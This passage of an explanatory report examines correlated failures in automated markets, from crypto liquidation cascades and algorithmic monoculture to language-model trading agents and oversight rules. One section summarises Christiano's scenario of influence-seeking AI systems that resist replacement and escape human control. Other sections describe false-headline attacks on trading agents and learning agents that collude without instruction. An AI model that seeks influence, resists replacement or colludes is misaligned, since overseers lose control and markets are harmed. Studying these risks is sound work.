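The software could also turn a cautious trader's account into a risky one. Suppose a trader owns $1 million of one coin and has bet $1 million against a similar one. When both fall, her bet makes a profit, so the exchange may close it to cover other people's losses, leaving her with only the falling coin. The law firm Seward & Kissel warns in its commentary *gone in 60 seconds* that this can lead to the rest of the portfolio being liquidated.

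Chitra estimates that Hyperliquid took between $45.0 million and $51.7 million more from winning traders than it needed to. He works at Gauntlet, a crypto risk-management firm, and his paper uses the estimate to argue for alternative rules that it proposes. Hyperliquid's founder told reporters that the exchange had worked as designed, with no downtime and no unpaid debts. Both claims can be true, because software can follow its rules exactly and still close more positions than necessary.

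Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, found from Hyperliquid's trading records that λ was only about 0.1 to 0.2 in the crash. Each dollar of forced selling therefore caused about 10 to 20 cents more, less than in the example with ten funds. The study was testing the spiral described in many accounts, such as The Defiant's *The Ultimate 10/10 Crash Autopsy*, in which liquidations lower prices and so cause more liquidations and deleveraging. One reason λ was low is that Hyperliquid's backstop absorbed 63% of the forced selling away from the open market, where it would have pushed prices down further. After the crash began, 88% of the forced selling took place within half an hour.

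On this evidence, the crash was severe mainly because the initial shock was large, many positions were vulnerable to it and buyers disappeared, and less because of the feedback loop. But the estimate comes from a single-author preprint, and it covers only one exchange, so it could miss a loop that ran between exchanges. It would be hard to repeat for Binance, the largest exchange, because Binance no longer publishes detailed liquidation records, according to Garcia Seuma's companion paper, *Where does the criticality live?* (2026).

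The companion paper also looked for early warnings in seven crypto crashes and found no single signal that worked in all of them. In six of the seven, the correlation between coins jumped when the crash began, typically to between 0.85 and 0.90. Before the October 2025 crash, the correlation had if anything been falling, so a risk manager waiting for it to rise would have had no warning.

Binance may also have added a shared point of failure. The Defiant reports that the exchange valued some traders' collateral using prices from its own order books rather than from several exchanges. With that method, if an asset's price collapses on one exchange, everyone using it as collateral there sees their collateral lose value at once, whatever they trade. AMBCrypto reports that Binance, in its own review, blamed economic news and market-wide risk controls rather than failures specific to the exchange.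 Binance has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but both explanations could be true.

### When overseers stop together

Binance said that market makers' risk controls automatically reduced the firms' exposure as prices fell and removed their orders from the market (Cryptonewz, 2026). According to FTI Consulting, the amount of bitcoin on offer at the best prices shrank by more than 90% on some major exchanges.

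White, who writes a newsletter about the crypto industry, describes a dispute over whether the market makers were wrong to withdraw. Some critics accused them of deserting their responsibilities, or even of coordinating their withdrawal. Others considered it normal risk management by firms with no duty to keep the market stable. Identical alarms would be enough to explain why the firms withdrew simultaneously without any agreement. In March 2026, Binance tightened its rules for market makers, but the changes described in Bloomberg Government's *Binance Tightens Market Making Rules In Wake of Crash Criticism* (2026) concern revenue sharing and manipulation, and would not stop an honest firm from leaving during a crash.

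Something similar seems to have happened in August 2007. Khandani and Lo simulated a market maker that traded every five minutes and found that it lost money on 6 and 7 August. Real market makers appear to have withdrawn some capital from 8 August, which made the other funds' sales move prices further. But a simulated market maker that took positions on 8 August and held them for five days earned about 8% without borrowing. Stopping protected each firm from the losses it could see, but only firms able to hold their positions for several days could earn that profit.

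When one firm stops trading, the others also have more reason to stop. Suppose ten dealers can together absorb £100 million of sales with a 1% fall in price. If five of them stop, the same sales might lower the price by 2%, which could trigger the remaining dealers' alarms. The withdrawals of May 2010 did the same kind of harm. A market-wide pause is different because it stops the forced sellers too.

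The correlation formula applies to overseers as well as software. A hundred traders who watch the same volatility measure and have the same instructions may be no more independent than a hundred copies of one program. They make the market safer only if some of them know something the others don't, or have the money and permission to keep trading when others stop.

### Monoculture without a shock

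In a monoculture, many decision makers rely on the same model, data or supplier, so they may all fail together when conditions change. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that monoculture can also lower the overall quality of decisions in normal conditions, even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

A hypothetical lending example shows how separate systems can fail together. Two banks can each make one loan, and only one of the three applicants runs a sound business. The banks choose one after the other, in random order, and each lends to the applicant it ranks highest among those still available. A commercial algorithm ranks the sound business first 65% of the time, second 17.5% and third 17.5%. Each bank's loan officer ranks it first 55% of the time, second 22.5% and third 22.5%. The two officers err independently.

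If both banks use the algorithm, they lend to its top two applicants, so the sound business gets a loan 82.5% of the time. If both rely on their officers, the first picks the sound business 55% of the time. When she doesn't, the second officer prefers it to the remaining applicant 66.25% of the time. Its total chance is:

0.55 + 0.45 × 0.6625 ≈ 84.8%

The officers do better together because the second can correct the first's mistake, while a second use of the algorithm only repeats its ranking. But the table of each bank's own chance of lending to the sound business shows that neither bank wants to give up the algorithm.

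| | Other bank uses the algorithm | Other bank uses its officer |
|---|---|---|
| This bank uses the algorithm | 41.3% | 49.1% |
| This bank uses its officer | 39.1% | 42.4% |

Each bank does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other bank does, so both use it. Each then has a 41.3% chance, compared with 42.4% if both relied on their officers.

The loss in this example is small, and later theory suggests that such losses may often be limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the loss in a model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in such markets. It leaves other models of monoculture as an open question.

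A change in conditions could make the loss much larger. If the algorithm became no better than guessing, the sound business would get a loan only 67% of the time. With the officers deciding, it would still get one 84.8% of the time, provided their knowledge had not gone out of date too. A firm that compares the two on past data would see only the algorithm's advantage.

### Could a correlated failure be permanent?

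The market failures of 2007 and 2025 ended within days or hours. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a future in which a "correlated automation failure" might never end. Paul Christiano researches AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend.

He argues that developers search through a huge number of possible systems during training and keep those that score well. Some of these may seek influence for its own sake, and they would score well because being useful is a good way to gain influence. As society hands more work to AI, such systems could become hard to find and remove. They would cooperate at first, but once people could no longer recover from a widespread failure, the systems would have less reason to cooperate and more reason to compete for control of what came afterwards.

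The failure could begin with a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack. A few automated systems would malfunction, making the disturbance larger and pushing other systems into conditions unlike their training data. Those would fail too, and frightened people would make further mistakes. Christiano thinks people would struggle to cope without the machines unless they had already made a large and expensive effort to depend on them less. He also warns that catching every small failure could prevent the medium-sized ones that might persuade society to act.

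In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano adds that many fast AI systems with specialised knowledge could make the world too complicated for people to follow. People would then find it harder to recognise that something has changed, which is the first step of any human intervention. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, he argued that reversing course would eventually become impossible because almost all the workers would be AI systems that didn't want to be replaced.

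The market evidence supports some of the middle steps of this argument. In August 2007, trouble at a few funds probably spread to many others that held similar positions, and models built on earlier data faced conditions that other funds' trades had created. People made things worse by selling or withdrawing at the same time. The events of October 2025 give weaker support to the idea that systems fail because conditions differ from their training data, since the exchanges' liquidation software was following fixed rules.

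The same evidence gives reasons to doubt that a disturbance must keep growing. Hyperliquid's λ was well below 1, and in 2007 prices began to recover on the fourth day. Khandani and Lo think new investors may have helped by buying underpriced shares. That kind of recovery needs people with money who are not in the same trade. Christiano's scenario assumes that everyone depends on the failing systems, which leaves no such people. Past recoveries therefore don't show that a much more automated economy would also recover.

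The markets of 2007 and 2025 provide no evidence on whether AI systems would seek influence. The funds' models and the exchanges' software had no aims of their own, and the failures can be explained without any. Christiano wrote that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be highly unlikely, but his warning about recovery doesn't depend on every detail. Even without influence-seeking systems, a bank that had dismissed the staff who could assess loans by hand would need time to replace them, and if its competitors had done the same, there would be few experienced people to hire.

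## Would trading agents built on the same AI models fail together?

A trading agent usually depends on a language model that its owner did not build, and a few companies supply most of these models. Thousands of agents could therefore misread the same news in the same way, even if their owners have never had any contact. There is good evidence that language models share mistakes, but much less that shared mistakes would bring down a real market, because nearly all tests so far have used simulated markets.

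### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers.

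Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, since a tempting wrong answer would attract people too. But models from the same company, or with the same architecture, had more errors in common. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. A firm that switches to a better model may therefore make more of the same mistakes as its competitors.

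Answering exam questions is very different from trading, but *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites several measurements that are closer to trading. In one, eight language models' predictions of share prices tended to move together. This isn't necessarily a fault, because models that interpret useful news correctly should make similar predictions.

Another study looked at a prediction market, where people bet on events such as elections. Ten language models that developers had tuned to human preferences were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. If that figure means the same as in the correlation formula used earlier for failing systems, the correlation ρ between the models comes from:

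1/1.4 = ρ + (1 − ρ)/10

This gives ρ ≈ 0.68. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of such forecasters would be worth only about 1.5 independent ones.

Wang and Saxena also describe a simulated market in which language-model traders mispriced assets together after reading the same misleading commentary. The more capable models acted more alike, which fits what Kim and colleagues found on the leaderboards.

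### Copying others and reading the same news

Agents can end up on the same side of a trade because they copy each other or interpret the same information in the same way. Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) tested the first possibility in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, with fairly reassuring results. They repeated a well-known herding experiment with language models in place of people. Traders act one after another, and each sees the earlier trades and a private clue about an asset's value. Traders herd if they ignore their own clues and follow the others.

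The language models relied mostly on their private clues and made more rational decisions than people had. Hansen and Lee suggest that wider use of AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles. However, when the instructions explicitly told the models to maximise profit, they followed the crowd in situations where that was the best strategy.

The experiment gives each trader a separate clue, but real trading agents often read the same news. If they all interpret a headline the same way, they can all make the same mistake without copying each other, just as lenders that use the same model can reject the same good borrowers. So language models could make a market more fragile even if they herd less than people do.

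### A false headline and 400 agents

Researchers had already shown that false or manipulated information can mislead trading agents. Wang and Saxena simulated whether the harm spreads to other agents or to the market, because none of the five attack studies they compare had examined this.

In the first test, three language models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google, each held a position in one company's stock. All three sold the whole position after a single false headline. They did the same when given a real hoax from 2000, a fake press release that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes. Human investors fell for that hoax too, so the test doesn't show that the models are more gullible than people.

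Next, they simulated a market with hundreds of agents that made the same decisions as these models. With 400 agents, the false headline caused a crash in every run. Each agent sold everything in one order, and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle, the time an agent takes to read its inputs and act. An owner would have had almost no time to react between the first sales and the last.

A second test, without false news, began with a crash about as large as that of May 2010. Adding 400 agents whose model sells when prices fall deepened the drop from 9.2% to 17.3%. Agents that buy after a fall would have cushioned it, so the result depends on the model and probably also on the owner's instructions.

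The trading pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks did not start in any of the 300 runs with the false headline. It starts only after the price has been stuck at the edge of its permitted range for 15 seconds, so a shorter fall might not trigger it. Two other controls removed both the headline crash and the extra fall in the second test. One freezes an agent's orders without waiting for the language model to respond. The other sets hard limits on losses in software outside the model.

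These controls are rare in academic designs. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 designs and found none that could interrupt trading without waiting for the language model. None checked both where a piece of news came from and whether a second source confirmed it. Seven of the 15 had public code, and none of those seven enforced a stop-loss or a position limit outside the model.

None of the seven could send orders to a broker either, so their developers may have expected users to add the limits along with the connection, though a user in a hurry might add only the connection. The most popular design has more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, but a star doesn't mean that anyone trades with the software. Other designers have been more careful. Zhang's AllPath, for example, uses ordinary software to check its selling rules.

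The ratings also depend on judgement. When a language model repeated the assessment, it disagreed with Wang and Saxena's ratings 53% of the time. They take this as a sign that detailed scoring still needs human experts, but the disagreement also suggests that some ratings are hard to determine.

The simulation shows how many similar agents it takes to cause a crash better than it shows how similar real agents are. Wang and Saxena had evidence that three models react alike to a headline, but they chose to make hundreds of agents react that way at the same time. If each of the 400 agents instead checked the news once an hour, at a different moment, their orders would arrive nine seconds apart on average, and buyers would have an hour to respond or find out that the headline was false.

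### Agents that learn by trial and error

Some trading agents learn from their own results instead of using a language model. In Q-learning, a program keeps a score for each action in each situation and updates it after every attempt. A simplified version, which leaves out the effect on future profits, is:

New score = (1 − α) × old score + α × latest profit

Here α sets how quickly the program learns. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) had such agents trade on private information in a simulated market. The agents learned to earn more than they could have in a competitive market, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate. When informed traders compete hard, their orders quickly reveal what they know and the profit disappears, so they all gain if they all trade less.

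The agents reached this outcome in two ways. The first occurred when there was little random trading. The agents learned to watch the price for signs that another agent was trading too much, and when they saw them, they traded aggressively for a while to make that behaviour unprofitable.

When there was a lot of random trading, the agents shared a flaw in how they learned. Suppose an agent gives a bold strategy a score of 10 and a cautious one a score of 3, and each new result has a weight of 0.2 when it updates a score. One unlucky loss of 50 cuts the bold strategy's score to 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2. The agent switches to the cautious strategy and seldom tries the bold one again, so it may never discover that the loss was bad luck. If every firm's agent learns like this, they all become too cautious.

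This second case is a clear example of separate systems making the same mistake because they share a design. But the result is weak competition and less informative prices, not a crash.

More recent work by Dou and Goldstein is more relevant to crashes. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026), informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. For example, speculators might buy a share worth £10 until its price reaches £11. Positive-feedback investors then push the price to £13, and the speculators sell to them. As the price drops, the same investors sell too and may push it below £10.

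Like positive-feedback investors, the agents that deepened the crash in Wang and Saxena's simulation sold when prices fell. One group of AI agents could therefore learn to profit from another group's predictable behaviour. An owner whose agent lost money this way might blame a change in the market, when in fact other agents had learned how hers trades.

A 2026 European Central Bank paper compared language models with Q-learning traders, and Central Banking reports that both amplified market distress. This doesn't contradict the Federal Reserve experiments, because a trader who ignores what others are doing can still decide from her own information that a share is too risky, and add to a fall in its price by selling.

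### Who already uses trading agents

Few regulated firms in the UK survey gave their AI agents broad autonomy. Private individuals can do so sooner because they don't need a risk committee's permission. In CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That's terrifying*, a hydrologist who had never traded before describes building a system with Claude Code. The system reads news and social media, uses a language model to estimate probabilities, and trades around the clock without supervision on prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi.

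The system chooses the size of its bets with the Kelly criterion, a formula from gambling. If a contract costs c dollars and pays $1 when an event happens, a bettor who believes the probability is p should stake this share of her money:

(p − c)/(1 − c)

At a price of 40 cents and an estimate of 55%, the stake is 25%. If the price drops to 25 cents and the estimate stays the same, the stake rises to 40%, so bots that share the estimate would buy more, which would cushion the fall. But if a news story makes the model cut its estimate to 20% while the price is still 40 cents, every bot with that estimate will try to sell.

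CNA's commentary also repeats reports that 14 of Polymarket's 20 most profitable accounts are bots, and that AI agents run more than 30% of its wallets. These figures don't show how much of the trading depends on language models. A bot can follow fixed rules, for instance by buying a contract on one exchange and selling it for slightly more on another. One person can also own many wallets, and a wallet may hold very little money. The commentary's claim that nearly all these systems rely on the same few models is plausible for new agents, but the commentary gives no count to support it.

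Robinhood, a US broker that serves mainly private investors, had reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena. That number isn't comparable to the 400 agents in their simulation, because the effect on prices depends on how much money the agents control, whether they hold the same shares, and how many other people are willing to buy.

Suppose each account holds $1,000. Together they hold $150 million, which is small compared with daily trading in the largest US companies. But suppose 1% of the accounts each hold $300 of shares in the same small company, and $500,000 of its shares normally trade each day. If the agents trading for those accounts all sell after the same headline, they will try to sell $450,000 of shares, nearly a normal day's volume. Early trouble is therefore more likely in smaller companies' shares than in the market as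 a whole.

Even agents that trade slowly can trade at the same time. If thousands of people ran nightly reviews like AllPath's with the same model, many of their orders could arrive when the market opened the next morning. Most owners would probably sleep through the hours they had to check the changes.

### How the Bank of England's view developed

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee looks for risks to the whole UK financial system. One of its members, Jonathan Hall, told Parliament's Treasury Committee in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time, according to Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. He named herding as something to watch.

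The Financial Policy Committee reached a similar conclusion on 1 April 2026. *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the committee did not think firms were yet using agentic AI in ways that posed a systemic risk, but warned that the risk could rise rapidly. The Bank of England repeated this conclusion in its reply to the Treasury Committee, which had accused the Bank of waiting to see what happened. Breeden answered that the Bank was already planning to test for herding that could make sell-offs worse.

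The hydrologist objects in CNA's commentary that the Financial Policy Committee was focusing on the wrong people. The committee had asked how regulated firms use agents, while thousands of individuals could be building their own. The objection is partly right, but many individuals trade through a regulated broker, and Robinhood was able to count at least some of its customers' agents. A home-made bot using an ordinary account would be harder to find.

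In June, the Bank of England's Breeden warned that AI agents could amplify volatility if they reacted in unison (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). The Bank was also exploring kill switches for trading, according to Computer Weekly (2026, *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*).

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) said that firms may rely more directly on AI systems for trading and portfolio decisions if those systems begin to outperform traditional models in tests. This could change how fast markets adjust to news and make firms' behaviour more correlated. The Bank asked whether regulators could detect and stop such collective behaviour, since even a firm that understands its own model perfectly may not know how many others will sell at the same time.

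Hall returned to the subject on 11 November in *Principals and Agents*, a speech listed in the Bank of England's *Speeches*. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports his warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. Hall had already raised the first two concerns in a 2024 speech about "deep trading agents", described in Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, and had said that heads of trading would be responsible if something went wrong. According to CNA's commentary, he has also warned of a monoculture in which firms no longer have any financial incentive to use a different model. The example of two banks that both prefer the more accurate algorithm shows how this could happen.

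The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, appeared to express more concern about AI in general. It noted that AI agents had become more sophisticated and that recent incidents had shown how hard they are to control, singly or in groups. It also warned that shared technologies and providers were creating deeper connections across the financial system. The summary links these developments mainly to cyber-attacks and operational failures, so they are not evidence that trading agents had begun to herd. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Financial Policy Committee also examined what could happen when several agents respond to similar information.

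Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised similar concerns on 16 November, warning that reliance on AI models could lead to herd-like trading and that self-learning algorithms could manipulate markets. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* also reports that 87% of the contacts in a Federal Reserve survey named AI as a risk to financial stability. But they were worried about cyber-attacks, complicated AI financing and disappointing AI profits, so the figure is weak evidence of risk from trading agents.

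### What simulations can show about real markets

A simulation lets researchers compare controls by repeating the same shock with and without each one. In a real crash, many things happen at once, and nobody can rerun the day without the exchange's pause. Wang and Saxena's finding that two controls removed both effects held across 15 variations of their set-up, so it is probably more reliable than the exact size of the crashes they simulated.

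Simulations can't show how likely a crash is, because that depends on facts the researcher has to assume. For example, outside investors may have helped prices recover in August 2007, and a simulated market with few of them will crash more easily than a real one with many. But if most outside investors come to use the same models as the sellers, a simulation based on today's markets could underestimate the risk.

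The agents also change quickly, so the results of a test of three language models may not apply to their successors, which could be better at spotting false news but also more alike. When a supplier updates a model, every agent that switches to the new version may start to behave differently on the same day. Their owners would then face changed conditions even if nothing had happened in the economy.

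The Bank of England is working with the London centre of the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub on Project Logos, which aims to let central banks observe language models acting as portfolio managers in a simulated market. In her May speech, Breeden also mentioned work with other countries' authorities on such methods (Breeden, in *Modernising money and markets*). A shared simulation would make it easier to test many models under the same conditions, but it would still need realistic figures for the number of agents and the money they control.

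Those figures would have to come from brokers, exchanges and AI suppliers. The commentary in CNA proposes that AI companies monitor and disclose how much their customers use their models for autonomous trading. With such records, researchers could use a model update as a natural experiment. They could compare accounts that switched to the new version with similar accounts that used other models:

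Effect of the update = change in how alike the switching accounts trade − change in how alike the other accounts trade

If the first group suddenly began buying and selling the same shares while the second did not, the update would be the likely cause. Researchers could learn this from an ordinary week of trading, without waiting for a crash.

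## What do the rules require of human overseers?

The main trading rules in the United States and Europe require firms to set limits in advance, monitor their systems, keep a way to stop them and name the people responsible. They do not require a person to approve each order. Lending rules give people a larger role in individual decisions, because one wrong decision can seriously harm an applicant. Most of these rules predate trading agents, and the trading rules apply in the same way whether a language model or a fixed formula sets an order's price.

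### The US market access rule

In November 2010, six months after the crash of 6 May, the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 for brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange, for themselves or for customers. It later enforced the rule against Knight. The rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires these brokers to have controls that reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is out of range or because they seem to duplicate earlier orders.

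Under the SEC's market access rule, software rejects orders that exceed the broker's limits, and people set those limits and check the results. Surveillance staff must receive reports of completed trades immediately. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of its financial limits, so customers cannot raise their own. At least once a year, the broker must review how well the controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

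The rule doesn't mention stressed or unusual markets, in which a limit set for calm days may be too loose or too tight. If a desk doubles a price limit during a bad week just after the yearly review, the new limit could stay in place for most of a year before the next required review.

### Where European rules put a person

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually known as RTS 6, is much more specific about people. The UK kept it after leaving the EU.

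| When | What people must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Before using a new or substantially updated algorithm | Someone chosen by senior management authorises it | Before use |
| During trading | The trader in charge and independent risk staff both monitor it | Software must raise alerts within five seconds, and staff must respond "in a timely manner" |
| After a strategy has repeated itself a set number of times | A designated member of staff switches the system back on | None |
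| When the firm still wants to send an order that its controls have blocked | Risk managers check the order and a designated individual authorises it | Before sending |
| In an emergency | Staff cancel any or all orders that have not yet traded | Immediately |
| Every year | Risk managers report on the firm's algorithms and controls, and senior managers approve the report | Annual |

Under the limit on repetition, the system switches itself off, and a person is needed only to restart it. The firm therefore doesn't depend on anyone recognising a fault while orders are going out. Knight Capital's router had no automatic shutdown in 2012.

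RTS 6 gives the software up to five seconds to raise an alert. At the rate Knight was trading, about 7,500 trades would have gone through in that time. Alerts are also of little use if nobody acts on them, as happened at Citigroup. RTS 6 sets only a general deadline for people to respond, probably because nobody can say in advance how long it should take to understand an unfamiliar problem.

The regulation also requires a firm to employ enough people who understand its algorithms, its strategies and how to monitor them, and to keep their training up to date. Risk and compliance staff need the skill to follow up automatic alerts and enough authority to challenge the traders. These requirements address two of the steps in a useful intervention, choosing well and acting in time, but they do not include any test of whether the staff would recognise that a market had changed.

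To use a kill switch, a firm must know which algorithm and which trader or client is behind every order. It also needs a policy on when to use the switch and a plan for the positions that remain afterwards. A shutdown must not create disorderly trading. A firm can rehearse shutting down its own systems, but it can't rehearse a day like 6 May 2010, when many firms stopped at the same time.

### Stress tests and changing limits

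RTS 6 requires that trading algorithms "continue to work effectively in stressed market conditions" and that staff be able to switch them off if necessary. It leaves open which conditions count as stressed, except in two tests that firms must run every year. One test uses twice the highest number of messages the firm reached in the previous six months, and the other uses twice the highest trading volume from the same period.

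Suppose a firm normally handles 2 million messages a day and its busiest day in the past six months had 4 million. It must test its systems with 8 million, twice that peak. A tenfold increase over normal volume, like the one some traders faced in May 2010, would bring 20 million. The required test volume also falls after a quiet period, even though a volatile one may follow.

More importantly, these tests measure only whether a system can process a flood of orders. That was a real problem in past crashes, but a system can handle every message and still forecast badly. When shares and bonds fell together in 2022, a fund's message traffic might have been ordinary. To test for such a change, the firm would have to invent scenarios in which the relationship between the model's inputs and outcomes is different. The regulation's general wording about stressed markets gives supervisors grounds to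 ask for these scenarios, but it doesn't explicitly require them.

A less prominent rule, better suited to changing conditions, requires firms to adjust their market and credit risk limits as prices and liquidity alter the effect of their orders. For example, if selling €10 million of a share normally moves its price by 0.1% but moves it by 0.5% in a thin market, a firm that wants to keep its impact at 0.1% should cut its limit to about €2 million. It can do this without knowing why the market has become thin.

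### ESMA's guidance of February 2026

A firm cannot avoid these rules by having a person approve orders. According to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), a firm is engaged in algorithmic trading if software chooses the price, size or timing of an order, even if a trader must authorise the order before it goes out.

Software that only tells a trader about an opportunity is outside the definition, provided the execution isn't algorithmic either. A language model that assists a trader could fall close to this line. If it suggests selling 5,000 shares at €12 and the trader types in those numbers, she has formally set the order herself, but on a busy day she may be doing little more than copying.

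The briefing followed the flash crash in Nordic shares in 2022, which Citigroup's mistyped order caused. In 2024, ESMA and national regulators examined firms' controls on outgoing orders and found that most firms had built them into their trading, but that practices differed and were not always robust. ESMA's advice deals with several of the weaknesses in the Citigroup case:

- Hard blocks are compulsory, and a trader should not be able to override one alone, or get round it by splitting the order.
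- Soft blocks are strongly recommended, and dismissing one should take some effort, such as typing in the details of the order again.
- Limits on size and value should apply to the whole order as well as to each of the smaller orders that an algorithm splits it into.

ESMA also expects firms to retest their order controls after a major change in market conditions that could make the controls ineffective. This is closer to a rule about distribution shift than anything in RTS 6 itself. However, someone at the firm must first decide that a major change has happened, which is the hardest part for many kinds of shift. Another recommendation, that firms count how often each control triggers, could help. If a price collar that normally blocks five orders a day blocks sixty, staff have a reason to investigate, even before they know whether the cause is new conditions or a fault.

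Firms must retest an algorithm after a material change, and ESMA warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change without anybody testing the result. If a model increases its typical order by 2% every week, that order will be 2.8 times as large after a year, although no weekly change looked important. ESMA suggests that firms consider retesting whenever they retrain a machine-learning component.

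ESMA (2026) describes its briefing as non-binding, but the law firm CMS, in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect. ESMA wants algorithms to be explainable and compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of them, but CMS points out that many AI tools may not be explainable.

### How well trading firms comply

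The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*, published in August 2025, looked at compliance with RTS 6 at ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. According to Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls*, most firms understood their obligations well, but the FCA found shortcomings in governance, testing, deployment and monitoring for market abuse. Compliance also varied significantly between firms.

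Of these weaknesses, poor testing is the most relevant when markets change, because testing is a firm's main chance to see how an algorithm behaves in conditions it hasn't traded in. An FCA review had already found in 2018 that firms needed to improve in some areas, including how they documented development and testing.

The FCA asked two of the ten firms for attestations, according to *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), its answer to a freedom of information request. An attestation is a formal statement to the regulator, normally from a senior manager, that the firm has fixed a problem or will do so. Ten firms are too few to represent the whole industry. The review also checked compliance and didn't measure losses, so it doesn't show whether firms with better records have better traders or are less likely to fail in a crash.

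### Credit scoring and bank models

The EU's AI Act sets stricter human oversight requirements for credit models than for trading algorithms. CMS explains that the Act classifies AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but not AI used in trading. The list of high-risk uses is reviewed every year, so trading could be added later.

Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, watch for anomalies and unexpected performance, and interpret output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse a result and to stop the system, and they should stay aware of automation bias. A separate article requires the lender to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them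 to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring.

"Unexpected performance" could include the effects of a distribution shift. With a credit model, though, those effects often appear only later, as defaults, so a loan officer can have all the powers in Article 14 and see no reason to use them. The Act sets no minimum share of bad decisions that an overseer should catch.

Guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from a wrong or misused model, fits this problem better because it concerns the people who watch the whole loan book. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervise US banks, issued the best-known version in 2011, and US supervisors revised it in 2026. Under the 2011 version, banks were to monitor whether changes in their products, clients or markets meant that a model needed adjusting or replacing, and to analyse overrides. If overrides consistently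 improved on the model's results, that was a sign that the model needed work. A bank following this advice would use its loan officers' corrections as an early warning, since a cluster of successful overrides for one industry may show where the data are out of date.

The Bank of England issued principles on model risk for banks in 2023. They apply to any technology but include points relevant to AI. In October 2025, the Bank's supervisors and the chief risk officers of some of the largest firms discussed how to apply the principles to machine learning, including independent validation and continuous monitoring.

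### Rules for agents that change their own strategies

Breeden said in June 2026 that a human in the loop "for all agent actions is unlikely to be realistic". This is consistent with the trading rules, which have never required one. She added that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that better governance and accountability arrangements might be necessary.

RTS 6 may be an example of what she meant. It is written for algorithms that people change and that then trade. A firm must record each material change to its trading software, including who made it and who approved it. If a regulated firm's agent rewrote its own strategies, as AllPath's did, the firm would have to decide which changes were material, and it might have nobody to name as the maker of those changes. The firm could have a person approve each one, which would bring back the delay. It could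 instead have a person approve in advance a range within which the agent may change its own rules, and the record would then show who chose the range.

A firm that buys trading software remains fully responsible for it, and ESMA expects the firm to be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. A trading desk can disconnect a language model in this way, but it can't inspect how the model was trained, and thousands of other firms may use the same model. In the UK, authorities can oversee a model's supplier directly once the Treasury designates that supplier as critical. The Bank of England told Parliament in April 2026 that the Treasury had not yet designated any suppliers, although a parliamentary committee wanted the major AI and cloud companies designated by the end of the year.

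The kill switches that Breeden has suggested exploring would go further than those in RTS 6, because they could limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

On 10 June 2026 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the main economies, opened a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI responsibly. The Board cannot make law, so national authorities will decide how much of its guidance becomes mandatory.

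### Does the law ask whether the person can do the job?

The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that lawmakers add people to automated systems too casually. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they see that an algorithm does something badly and add a person who is supposed to do it well, assuming that the combination will have the strengths of both. But people behave differently when they work with a machine than when they work alone, and the combination creates its own problems, such as double counting and reduced effort.

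Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to regulate the whole system, including the person, the software, the screen design and the organisation around them, as regulators already do for railways and nuclear reactors. They do not argue for removing people. They also want the law to specify the person's role, because someone who corrects mistakes needs knowledge and time, while someone whose job is to slow decisions down may need neither. They used the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act as an example of what to avoid. The final Act partly met their objection by requiring that overseers have competence, training and authority.

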